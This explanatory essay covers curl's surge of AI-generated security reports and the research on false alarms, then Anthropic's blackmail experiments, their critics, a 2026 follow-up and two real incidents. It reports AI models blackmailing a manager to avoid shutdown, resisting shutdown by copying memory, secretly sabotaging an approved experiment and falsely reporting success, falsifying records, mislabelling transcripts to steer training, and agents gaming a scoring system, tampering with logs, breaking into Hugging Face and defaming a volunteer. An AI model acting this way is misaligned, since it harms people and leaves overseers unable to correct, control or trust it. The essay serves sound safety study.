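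In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) described a report that blamed a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugging session and crash. He feared that the flood of such reports would harm the team's sleep and mental health and lead them to reject real reports.

The project received 181 reports in 2025, up from 86 in 2024, according to Stenberg's weekly email *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*. In one week that December, the team received twelve reports and confirmed none of them (*[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*).

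But people were also finding real problems with AI. Two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, had used AI tools to list 809 possible problems in curl. According to *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, about 15 percent were real, which is roughly 120 repairs. By mid-December, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was about to announce (*[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*).

About 85 percent of the companies' list was wrong or not worth fixing, yet Stenberg was glad to have it, probably in part because the team could work through it at its own pace with help from the people who had made it. A vulnerability report from a stranger needs immediate attention, and the stranger may not understand it well enough to answer questions. The burden of false alarms therefore depends on more than how common they are.

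Stenberg considered charging a fee that honest reporters would get back, but he thought it hostile for an open project, and curl had no system for handling the payments. HackerOne, the website curl used for reports, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad ones, but they could open new accounts. Stenberg (2026) finally announced on 26 January, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, that the project would stop offering rewards at the end of the month.

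### Better reports, and more of them

The false reports largely disappeared within weeks. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of genuine vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 percent. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and nearly all the people submitting them had used AI.

The end of the bounty may have discouraged people who only wanted money, but better AI tools were probably the main reason for the improvement. More than twenty other projects told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend. Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. Tarreau recalled that the kernel received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then perhaps ten a week as AI slop was added. By April 2026 it received five to ten a day, most of them correct.

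Correct reports take longer to deal with than obvious nonsense, because someone has to fix the flaw and write an announcement. On one day in May, curl received 18 reports, as many as it used to get in two months (*[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). In June it fixed 18 flaws in one release, a record for the project. One was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

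The team then refused to handle vulnerability reports all July, except for customers with support contracts. Stenberg later said this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to work they enjoyed, and no emergency came up. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but he would have been surprised if they had.

The project may have been lucky with the timing. On 15 September, six weeks after it reopened, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a curl flaw she had found with the company's new scanning service. A malicious server could interrupt an upload and make curl use memory it had already released, and might then run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg thought a crash was much more likely, because the attack depended on the upload's size and the exact layout of the victim's memory. Still, the team rated the flaw High, a rating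 it had given only two others since 2021, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If Tong had reported it on 1 July, the team would not have read her report until August.

By November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as its bounty had produced from April 2019 to July 2025. It received more good reports that year than in any other, but it was also the year when the project stopped paying for reports and then stopped accepting them for a month. Neither decision seems to have kept many genuine finders away, but the risk that Stenberg described in February was real, because a team exhausted by false reports has less attention for the ones that matter.

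### Real bugs that hardly matter

On 5 November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team agreed with one.

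These reports helped improve curl, but calling a bug a vulnerability creates work for other people too. Every CVE that curl publishes prompts security teams around the world to check their systems and install updates. Staff at a large American power company once asked Stenberg to update a copy of curl's code that their scanner had flagged on a Windows machine. He couldn't, because another application had installed it, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

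Refusing a CVE number can also create work for a project. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug that could make it accept the wrong security certificate for a web address whose name began with a dot. The internet's address system does not allow such names, so an attack would have needed someone to set one up on the victim's machine or network. Curl refused to assign a CVE number, and the person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, which runs the catalogue. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June before agreeing with the project on 24 June, more than six months after the fix.

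In October 2026 curl began asking finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly more time to use those flaws before a patched version comes out. Stenberg accepted the risk because the team could not keep up otherwise. The project also became stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

### Whether people stop responding

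The curl team had good reasons to keep reading, but someone who hears a siren can ignore it. Nautilus described the town of Carnation, Washington, where a siren meant to warn of a dam failure had repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident said she would now wait to learn whether an alarm was real, though she thought this was probably the wrong decision. Another drove to an evacuation site every time it sounded.

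Researchers have studied this cry-wolf effect most closely with tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Their statistical model accounted for other influences, such as the tornado's strength. An area whose ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, could expect 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

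If false alarms caused that difference, they led to deaths. But the study counted casualties and did not observe what people did when they heard a warning, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the model did not include.

Studies of self-reported behaviour have produced conflicting results. One group of social scientists found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted how people responded to warnings, but not how high they thought the ratio was. The people surveyed also had very different ideas of what counted as a false alarm. These findings fit poorly with the simplest version of the cry-wolf theory, in which people notice false alarms, lose trust and stop responding.

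In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) report four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the number of tornado warnings in a county nor the share that were false alarms predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more inclined to act, perhaps because they paid more attention to warnings in general. However, the surveys relied on people's own accounts, and people may remember taking shelter more often than they did.

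Experiments can show whether false alarms change people's behavior, because the researcher decides how many each person receives. In experiments that LeClerc and Joslyn published in 2015, volunteers decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Treatment cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. Volunteers who received more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less and made worse decisions. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions.

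The experiments are good evidence that false alarms can reduce trust, though the volunteers had only imaginary roads at stake. Together with the surveys, they suggest that this effect is real but doesn't always occur, and that a few extra false alarms may do little harm. The experiments also support publishing the conditions an attack needs, since that lets people judge how probable it is.

### Browser warnings and security alerts

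In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Chrome users clicked past about 70 percent of warnings about a website's security certificate, and Firefox users clicked past 33 percent. These warnings often have innocent causes, such as an expired certificate or a computer with the wrong date. Users of both browsers clicked past less than a quarter of warnings about malware and fake login pages.

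So people ignore some security warnings more than others. False alarms may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of warning, but they cannot easily explain the difference between the browsers, which displayed certificate warnings differently. Firefox, for example, required more clicks to continue.

Repetition also dulls people's attention, even if every warning is correct. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings, and activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply at the second viewing. This effect, called habituation, differs from losing trust after a false alarm. Anderson's team could reduce habituation by changing how the warning looked, but that would not help someone who had correctly learned that the warning was usually wrong.

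Professionals have a harder version of the problem. Many companies have a security operations centre, a team that watches their network for signs of attack. Even a very good detector will send that team mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million events on a network are attacks, and that the detector catches 99 percent of attacks but also raises an alarm for 1 percent of harmless events:

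```
Real alarms:     100 × 0.99     =    99
False alarms:    999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
Share real:      99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%
```

An analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99 percent of the time and would miss every attack the detector caught.

For their 2022 paper *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, then interviewed 21. The staff confirmed that false alarms were very common, though the study did not measure a rate. Most of these alarms had a real but harmless trigger, such as an employee doing something unusual for a legitimate reason. curl's maintainers had the same difficulty with Anthropic's scanner, because most of the problems it reported were real flaws in the code that did not affect security.

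The best-known missed alert occurred at the American retailer Target in late 2013, when monitoring software flagged malware on the company's network and the security team decided that the alert did not need immediate follow-up. Intruders stole about 40 million customers' card numbers. The team may have made that decision because it had already received too many alerts, but the public record does not establish this.

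### When a warning is worth acting on

A warning can usually be false and still deserve a response. In the simplest version of the calculation, p is the probability that the harm will happen if you do nothing, L is the loss you would avoid by acting, and C is the cost of acting. You should act if:

```
p × L > C
```

Trust adds another cost. If people respond to an alarm and nothing happens, they may respond more slowly next time. Call the expected cost of that slower response T. You pay it only when the alarm is false, which has a probability of 1 − p, so you should act if:

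```
p × L > C + (1 − p) × T        or        p > (C + T) / (L + T)
```

Suppose a security manager learns of a new flaw in her company's web server. She can call in staff tonight to install the patch, for $5,000, or wait for next week's routine update. A break-in would cost $400,000, and she values the trust lost through a false emergency at $8,000. With these invented figures, we can compare three flaws that differ only in how likely an attack is before the routine update.

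| Chance of a break-in | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of acting, without trust | Cost of acting, with trust | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 | $5,000 | $12,600 | Patch tonight |
| 2% | $8,000 | $5,000 | $12,840 | Depends on how much trust is lost |
| 0.5% | $2,000 | $5,000 | $12,960 | Wait for the routine update |

If the chance is 5 percent, the manager should call in her staff, even though 19 out of 20 such emergencies will turn out to be unnecessary. A flaw like React2Shell could fit this case, because anyone could exploit it by contacting the server. If the chance is 0.5 percent, she should wait, even if she ignores the effect on trust. Badlock probably fit this second case for most companies, because the attacker first had to get between two particular machines.

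The middle row depends on T, which nobody seems to have measured for security teams. If Lim and colleagues are right that false alarms barely change people's behaviour, T is close to zero and the manager should patch tonight. If the tornado casualties in Simmons and Sutter's study reflect a real loss of trust, T could be large and she should hold off to preserve her staff's patience. T may also apply to some correct alarms, because when a patch stops an attack, staff may see no sign that the attack was real.

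The manager has to estimate p for her own company. Attackers use between 1 and 6 percent of all flaws at some point, but that figure is only a starting point because it covers attacks on anyone and combines flaws that require very different levels of initial access. She can also look for a cheaper response. If she could block the attack for $200 by switching off an unused feature, acting would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.05 percent, ignoring any effect on trust.

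The calculation works less well when one person does the work of responding and someone else avoids the loss. A report to curl with a 5 percent chance of being right is well worth reading for the sake of everyone who uses the software, but the volunteer who reads it loses an evening and gains very little. The sender of a false report may have spent only a minute writing a prompt.

Stenberg has therefore asked finders to do more of the work. He wants them to open each report with a short explanation in their own words, check that the documentation does not already describe the behaviour, and include code that reproduces the problem, ideally with a suggested fix. Writing that code used to be one of the hardest parts of a report. With AI tools, Stenberg wrote in late 2026, it takes "just a prompt or two".

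## Anthropic's blackmail experiments and the AI incidents of 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released an AI model, Claude Opus 4, along with a system card, a document describing how the company had tested the model. One test that drew wide attention was set in a simulated office, where the model threatened to reveal a manager's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Anthropic then published a fuller set of experiments on 16 models from several developers, and nearly all of them sometimes did the same.

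The people in the office were fictional, so the dispute that followed resembled one over a theoretical attack. The experiments worked, but critics doubted that they showed much about AI models in ordinary use. Then, in 2026, one AI agent attacked a real person's reputation, and hundreds of others took part in a break-in at a real company.

### The Summit Bridge emails

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending an email, as well as answer questions. In the first version of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking a mouse. It played Alex, an agent that handled all the email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Alex had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness.

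In the emails, the company's new board wanted to replace Alex with a system called NALA, which had a more global focus. Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, was about to wipe Alex. Other emails showed that Kyle, who was married, was having an affair. The model listed five options, including doing nothing, and chose a veiled threat. It told Kyle that the next seven minutes would determine whether the two of them handled things professionally.

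Having models operate a desktop was too slow for hundreds of runs, so the researchers gave the 16 models similar emails as plain text and ran each test 100 times per model. They didn't tell the models to blackmail anyone, but they removed other ways to avoid being replaced. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and Kyle's possible successors agreed with him. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. A model could still do the right thing by accepting its replacement.

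### What the models did

The researchers varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. The table gives results for half of the models.

| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking documents, with goal conflict only | Letting Kyle die, with replacement and goal conflict |
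|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% | About 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% | Excluded |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 44% | Excluded |

The emails in the replacement-only test described NALA as having exactly the same priorities as Alex and being better at the job. Some models expressed doubt about this, and some cited an invented rule that their ethics permitted self-preservation.

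In the document test, a competitor asked for a military contractor's confidential blueprints. The company had guaranteed that it would not replace or restrict the model, so self-preservation was not a plausible motive.

In the last and least realistic test, Kyle was trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived". Anthropic excluded six models that cancelled the call more than 1 percent of the time even when the scenario gave them no reason to let Kyle die, because they had probably misunderstood the situation.

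When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked a document, in one run. That is good evidence that the threat and the conflict caused the behaviour. But by the 3/n shortcut, 100 clean runs rule out only rates above about 3 percent for any one model. A company with agents reading thousands of inboxes would want to rule out much lower rates.

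Telling the models not to blackmail or leak helped only partly. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent when it was directly told not to use people's personal affairs as leverage. In a version with both the threat and the conflict, a similar instruction about confidential information cut its leak rate from 96 to 75 percent. Its assigned goal mattered more. Without the threat, it leaked documents in 84 percent of runs when its goal was to defend individual autonomy, but in 2 percent when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

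The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. In about 107 of 500 runs, it stated that the situation was real, and it blackmailed Kyle in 59 of those (55.1 percent). In 324 runs, it stated that it was in a test, and it blackmailed him in about 21 of those (6.5 percent). If those statements reflect what drove its behaviour, tests may underestimate how badly a model would act outside them. But Anthropic acknowledged that a model's written reasoning does not reliably describe how it produced its answer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

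Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no such case in real use of its own or anyone else's models. It did not expect such cases to be common, and said its research had found no tendency for models to blackmail people spontaneously.

### How the story spread

Most news coverage of the blackmail experiment failed to stress that the researchers had set out to make the model commit blackmail and had tried repeatedly. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* cited the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" and noted that the experiment had come up in Congress.

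Aengus Lynch, the blackmail study's lead author, told Transformer that he wanted to educate people about the risks, and asked what better way there was than a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". If a model planned to email the chief executive, the team added a line saying he was on a plane. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, responded that it was easy to steer a model towards a result that would make headlines.

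Anthropic stated the limits of the work clearly and early, but it also wrote that models "consistently chose harm over failure". "Consistently" was too strong, because four of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle in 15 percent of runs or fewer, even when the scenario included both the threat and the conflict.

### Lessons from a chimp

The most detailed criticism came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., July 2025) compared research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

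A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange.

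Summerfield and colleagues thought research on scheming had similar faults. It relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models as if they had human intentions. Their best example of a misleading anecdote was the story that GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model.

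They mainly objected that the blackmail study's scenario pushed the model towards the unethical choice, so the results showed little about how often a model would make that choice in a less artificial situation. They compared the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but does not break anyone's knees after the performance.

This is a fair objection to anyone who reads 96 percent as a forecast. But the complaint about missing controls does not fit the blackmail study well, because Anthropic had tested versions without the threat or the conflict. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledged that not every criticism applied to every paper. They were also a little unfair in writing that the researchers "admit" in supplementary materials to having closed off other options, since Anthropic's main article has a section on that.

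### Whether confusing instructions explain it

Another explanation is that the models had no wish to survive and were just trying to follow contradictory orders. In one experiment, models were told to solve a series of maths problems, then received an order to shut down partway through. Some overwrote the shutdown command, which looked like self-preservation but could also have been an attempt to finish the problems as instructed. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a model might waver in the same way between two desserts if it was told to recommend one but had information that the other was better, and that nobody would consider this a danger to humanity.

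Other researchers then removed the conflict from simple shutdown scenarios, and the models shut down every time. Confusion is therefore the better explanation for those tests.

Unclear instructions explain less of the blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86 percent of runs when it had no assigned goal and its replacement shared its priorities, and in 37 percent of runs after it was explicitly told not to use personal affairs as leverage. In a later rerun with Anthropic's published code, ranking the model's instructions by importance reduced harmful behaviour more than simple warnings did, so unclear priorities probably contributed.

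Small details of the prompt also affected the results. One critic rewrote the scenario to be more realistic, with more professional colleagues and a routine switch from Claude to a competitor's model. Claude Opus 4 still tried to undermine the switch in about half the runs, but it attempted blackmail in only one of 30. The critic then removed instructions that encouraged the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten runs of one version, the model showed no signs of self-preservation. Removing those instructions from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

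These were small, informal tests, but they support both sides. The behaviour did not require Anthropic's exact scenario, and an ordinary-looking instruction could switch much of it on or off. A company might well write such an instruction without realising its effect.

### The defenders' replies

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the blackmail study, welcomed much of the criticism. He agreed that estimating how often a model will misbehave requires good controls. But he said the blackmail study was instead looking for failures in the training meant to make models safe. If a developer wants its model never to blackmail anyone, a single counterexample shows that the training has not fully worked, however odd the situation.

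Hubinger told critics that the artificial set-up was "extremely front-and-centre" in Anthropic's discussion of the work, and he did not think researchers were necessarily to blame when others misread it. He also used the actor comparison to defend the experiments, arguing that if a model is always playing some character, people need to know what its usual character, the helpful assistant, will do under pressure.

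Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, felt that critics were grouping his work with weaker studies. In December 2024 he had reported that a model changed its behaviour to avoid retraining, and Summerfield's team had praised that experiment's control condition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, told Transformer that he wished machine-learning researchers had more training in experimental design. But he thought the field would also keep needing faster, less rigorous exploration because AI was changing so quickly.

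Two academics interviewed by Transformer wanted a clearer separation between demonstrations and scientific measurement. Harry Mayne of Oxford University thought frightening demonstrations were a valid way to persuade policymakers, as long as people did not mistake them for measurements. José Orallo of Cambridge University thought it was not enough to try a prompt and announce a discovery. For him, the important safety questions were how likely the behaviour was, what made it more likely, and why it happened.

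Hubinger's argument holds for his claim that safety training had failed in at least one kind of situation. It does not help answer Orallo's first question, though readers could easily mistake "96 percent" for an answer. Lynch's wish to shock people made that mistake more likely, even though the published article was careful.

### The summer 2026 follow-up

A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in new simulations for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. An AI program called Petri played the people and systems around each model, and another model usually classified the results. Most of the figures come from 20 runs per model.

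In one scenario, a research agent at an AI company objected to an experiment that its managers had approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. In the run Lynch and colleagues described in most detail, it made the experiment do nothing, reported success, and admitted this only when a manager asked directly. Ten other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, though many blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team.

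In another scenario, the founder of a failing company wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 falsified company records for him in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.5 also made the opposite mistake in at least one run, warning the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. The researchers thought the model should have refused to help any further, because it might have been wrong about his guilt.

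In the third scenario, models could leak a company's confidential safety results, but they rarely did. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked them in three of 20 runs, and no other model did so more than once. In an earlier version, however, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its messages to outsiders were blocked, so it gave a nervous employee evidence and helped her word a public question.

The fourth experiment came closest to meeting the demand for controls. Developers often use one model to grade another's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They told the grading model, Claude Opus 4.8, that developers would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar refusals in future models. It then gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 attempts. When the researchers said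 that developers would instead use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose, the error rate fell to 3.3 percent.

Only the stated consequence had changed, so it must have caused most of the errors. Adding an explicit option to decline reduced the errors, but Opus 4.8 still chose the wrong label in 16.7 percent of attempts. GPT-5.5 had a much lower error rate in the original test, at 11.1 percent, but the researchers had picked refusals that reflected values Claude models tend to defend. They had not looked as hard for topics that might bias other companies' models.

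Lynch and colleagues gave the same warning about all their comparisons. They had searched for interesting failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a low rate might only mean that they had not found a version in which that model fails. Twenty runs is also a small sample. Gemini intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 34 to 74 percent, and a model that never did so in 20 runs could still have a true rate of about 15 percent.

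They also reported that Anthropic had made substantial progress on the original blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, no longer blackmailed anyone. But when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented the model's awareness of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. So part of the improvement depended on the model recognising a test, which is easier when the scenario is famous. Even 7 percent is far below the 2025 rate of 79 percent for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, so most of the improvement was probably real.

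### An attack on a volunteer

The first well-documented incident outside a simulation came in February 2026 and involved matplotlib, a free tool for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its volunteer maintainers, like curl's, were struggling with a flood of poor AI-generated contributions. They required every submission to involve a human who understood the code, so one of them, Scott Shambaugh, rejected a change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun.

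The agent responded by publishing an article that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised.

Shambaugh compared the attack to Anthropic's blackmail tests and wrote that the danger was no longer theoretical. He dismissed the argument that such agents are only playing characters, writing that if a man breaks into your house, it makes no difference whether he is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle.

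It was harder to establish whether the agent had acted alone. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it running on their own computer. Shambaugh examined the agent's public activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in, according to a copy of his findings in the AI Incident Database. He considered this good evidence of autonomy. The pattern shows that software carried out most of the activity, but a person could still have typed one instruction at the right moment.

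The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* that the agent's owner then came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". He had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to free software on its own, and he had switched it between several companies' models. He denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, though The Decoder noted that this was his own account, and he apologised to Shambaugh. He also said that the agent's personality file had gained lines telling it not to stand down and to champion free speech, but that he did not know which model had added them.

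If the owner is telling the truth, nobody asked the agent to attack, but its instructions made a fight more likely. That is close to what the blackmail experiments had found. Here too, a person was responsible for an obstacle to the agent's goal, and the agent had information about him. But it attacked him in public rather than threatening him in private, and it still had other options, such as submitting its code to another project.

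Lynch and colleagues later built a simulation based on the incident. In the simulation, the owner told the agent to shut down. Gemini copied its memory to a public website, and when the owner told it to remove the copy, it secretly made another.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI later let three outsiders investigate at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was Greenblatt. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

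OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face (noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that the agents took only four hours to develop a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results, and also tried to tamper with logs.

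METR concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They behaved as if they wanted a better score, although no one had threatened to replace them and no executive was obstructing them.

At least one agent worked out that another had probably uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face, judged this to be wrong and declined to join in. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it. Another reader objected to OpenAI's strict conditions on the investigators' access. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

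According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts examined were fake. The investigators therefore had to worry about false traces, as well as the problem that investigators of Heartbleed or Spectre faced, that an attack might leave no trace.

### What the experiments had anticipated

The 2026 incidents confirmed the blackmail experiments' finding that a model could take a seriously harmful step nobody had requested because it helped the model finish a task. MJ Rathbun also pressured the person who stood in its way, as the models in the experiments had pressured Kyle. It is less clear whether the agents in these incidents recognised an action as wrong and did it anyway. In 2025 Grok 3 Beta had described blackmail as "risky and unethical" before recommending it, but the agent at OpenAI that judged the attack malicious did not take part.

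The motive was different from the one in Anthropic's best-known results, which involved a threat to the model's existence. Nobody seems to have threatened the agents at OpenAI. Anthropic's document test, in which the model faced no threat, was therefore a better guide than the blackmail that made the headlines. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the future of AI, had come closer to predicting the motive. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recalled, it had warned that training agents to complete tasks would give them goals based on success at those tasks.

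The 2025 experiments also tested one agent at a time, so they could not have shown what hundreds of agents might do together. In a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the incident "a major warning shot".

Critics had reasonably objected that Lynch's team kept removing a model's options until only harm or failure remained. The 2026 incidents happened without that constraint. The agents at OpenAI could have attempted the tasks honestly and accepted a lower score, and MJ Rathbun could have moved on to another project. However, ExploitGym tested hacking, so the break-in is a poor guide to how the same models treat ordinary customers.

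In 2025 the worry about realism was that a model would behave well in a test and badly in the real world. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a test can also do real damage itself. A developer therefore has to make sure that agents in a hacking test cannot reach anyone else's systems.

Neither incident provides a reliable rate. About 58 percent of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack, but they were reading one another's messages, so they can't be treated as 1,200 separate experiments. One persuasive early message could have led hundreds of them to join.

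## When doubt was justified, and how the same tests apply to AI demonstrations

People who doubted a security warning were sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong, and they usually had to decide before anyone knew of a victim. People who hear about a new AI demonstration are in the same position. The security cases help separate doubts that were reasonable at the time from doubts that turned out to be right by luck.

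### Eight warnings compared

| Warning | Starting access | What finders had shown working | Who checked it | Who could gain from the alarm | Repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 forgeries, 1996–2012 | A certificate authority that used MD5, and a way to redirect traffic | A forged certificate authority, in 2008 | Several teams of cryptographers | Researchers, in reputation | Replacing MD5 everywhere, over many years | Spies used it in Flame |
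| Heartbleed, 2014 | A connection to the server | Theft of passwords and secret keys | Two separate finders | Codenomicon, in publicity | A patch | Attacks within a day |
| Badlock, 2016 | A position between an administrator and the central server | Copying a Windows network's account database | Microsoft | SerNet, which sold Samba support | A large update that broke some logins | No known attack |
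| WhatsApp, 2017 | Control of WhatsApp's server or the target's phone number | Reading undelivered messages | Outside experts, after publication | The Guardian, in readers | Holding back messages when keys change | No known victim, but some activists confused |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2018 | A program or web page running on the machine | Reading protected memory | Chip and software makers | Researchers, in reputation | Patches that slowed some work by up to half | No known attack |
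| AMD flaws, 2018 | Administrator access | Malicious code in protected parts of the chips | Trail of Bits, Check Point and AMD | CTS and possibly investors | Firmware updates | AMD confirmed the flaws |
| VLC, 2019 | A victim who opened a file in an outdated copy | A crash | VideoLAN, after the warnings | Nobody obvious | None in the current version | Score cut from 9.8 to 5.5 |
| React2Shell, 2025 | A connection to the server | No confirmed public exploit at first | React's developers | Nobody obvious | A patch | Attacks within hours |

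The access an attacker needed at the start was the best guide to whether doubt was justified. Heartbleed and React2Shell required only a connection to the server, and attackers exploited both almost immediately. MD5 is the exception, because someone exploited its weakness even though forgery required unusual access.

A working demonstration was a poorer guide. Most of these attacks worked in the laboratory, including several with no known victims, while React2Shell had no confirmed public exploit on the day attackers began using it. The finder's interests were an even poorer guide. Codenomicon gained publicity from Heartbleed just as SerNet did from Badlock, so a motive to exaggerate justified checking a claim but not rejecting it.

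### What a sound doubt requires

A doubter can start by asking what the attack gives attackers beyond the access they already have. Raymond Chen's administrator gained nothing from the file that forced a restart, but the flaws CTS reported let an administrator's malware survive a reinstallation of Windows. A doubter who objects that the attacker needs high privileges therefore also has to show that someone with those privileges would gain nothing useful, and being harder to detect counts as useful.

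Doubts that an attack's conditions will be met are only as strong as the evidence on how often those conditions occur. Rapid7 had good reason to doubt Badlock, because an attacker in a position to exploit it usually had better options. People who doubted MD5 forgeries assumed, without evidence, that certificates' serial numbers were unpredictable, but RapidSSL's were predictable.

Having outsiders try to reproduce a reported flaw settles less than people often expect. It would have exposed the false claim about VLC, but not the mistake in the Guardian's story about WhatsApp.

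### The work-averse attacker

Even a useful attack with realistic conditions may go unused if attackers have something easier. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Building an exploit costs money up front, and its value shrinks as people install patches. An attacker who can already break into many computers should therefore put off building another exploit as long as:

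```
C / (r × N)  >  δ / (λ + δ)  ×  (share with new exploit − share without it)
```

C is the cost of the new exploit, and r × N is the most the attacker could earn from all N computers. The shares are the fractions of those computers that the attacker can break into. λ is the rate at which people install patches, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income.

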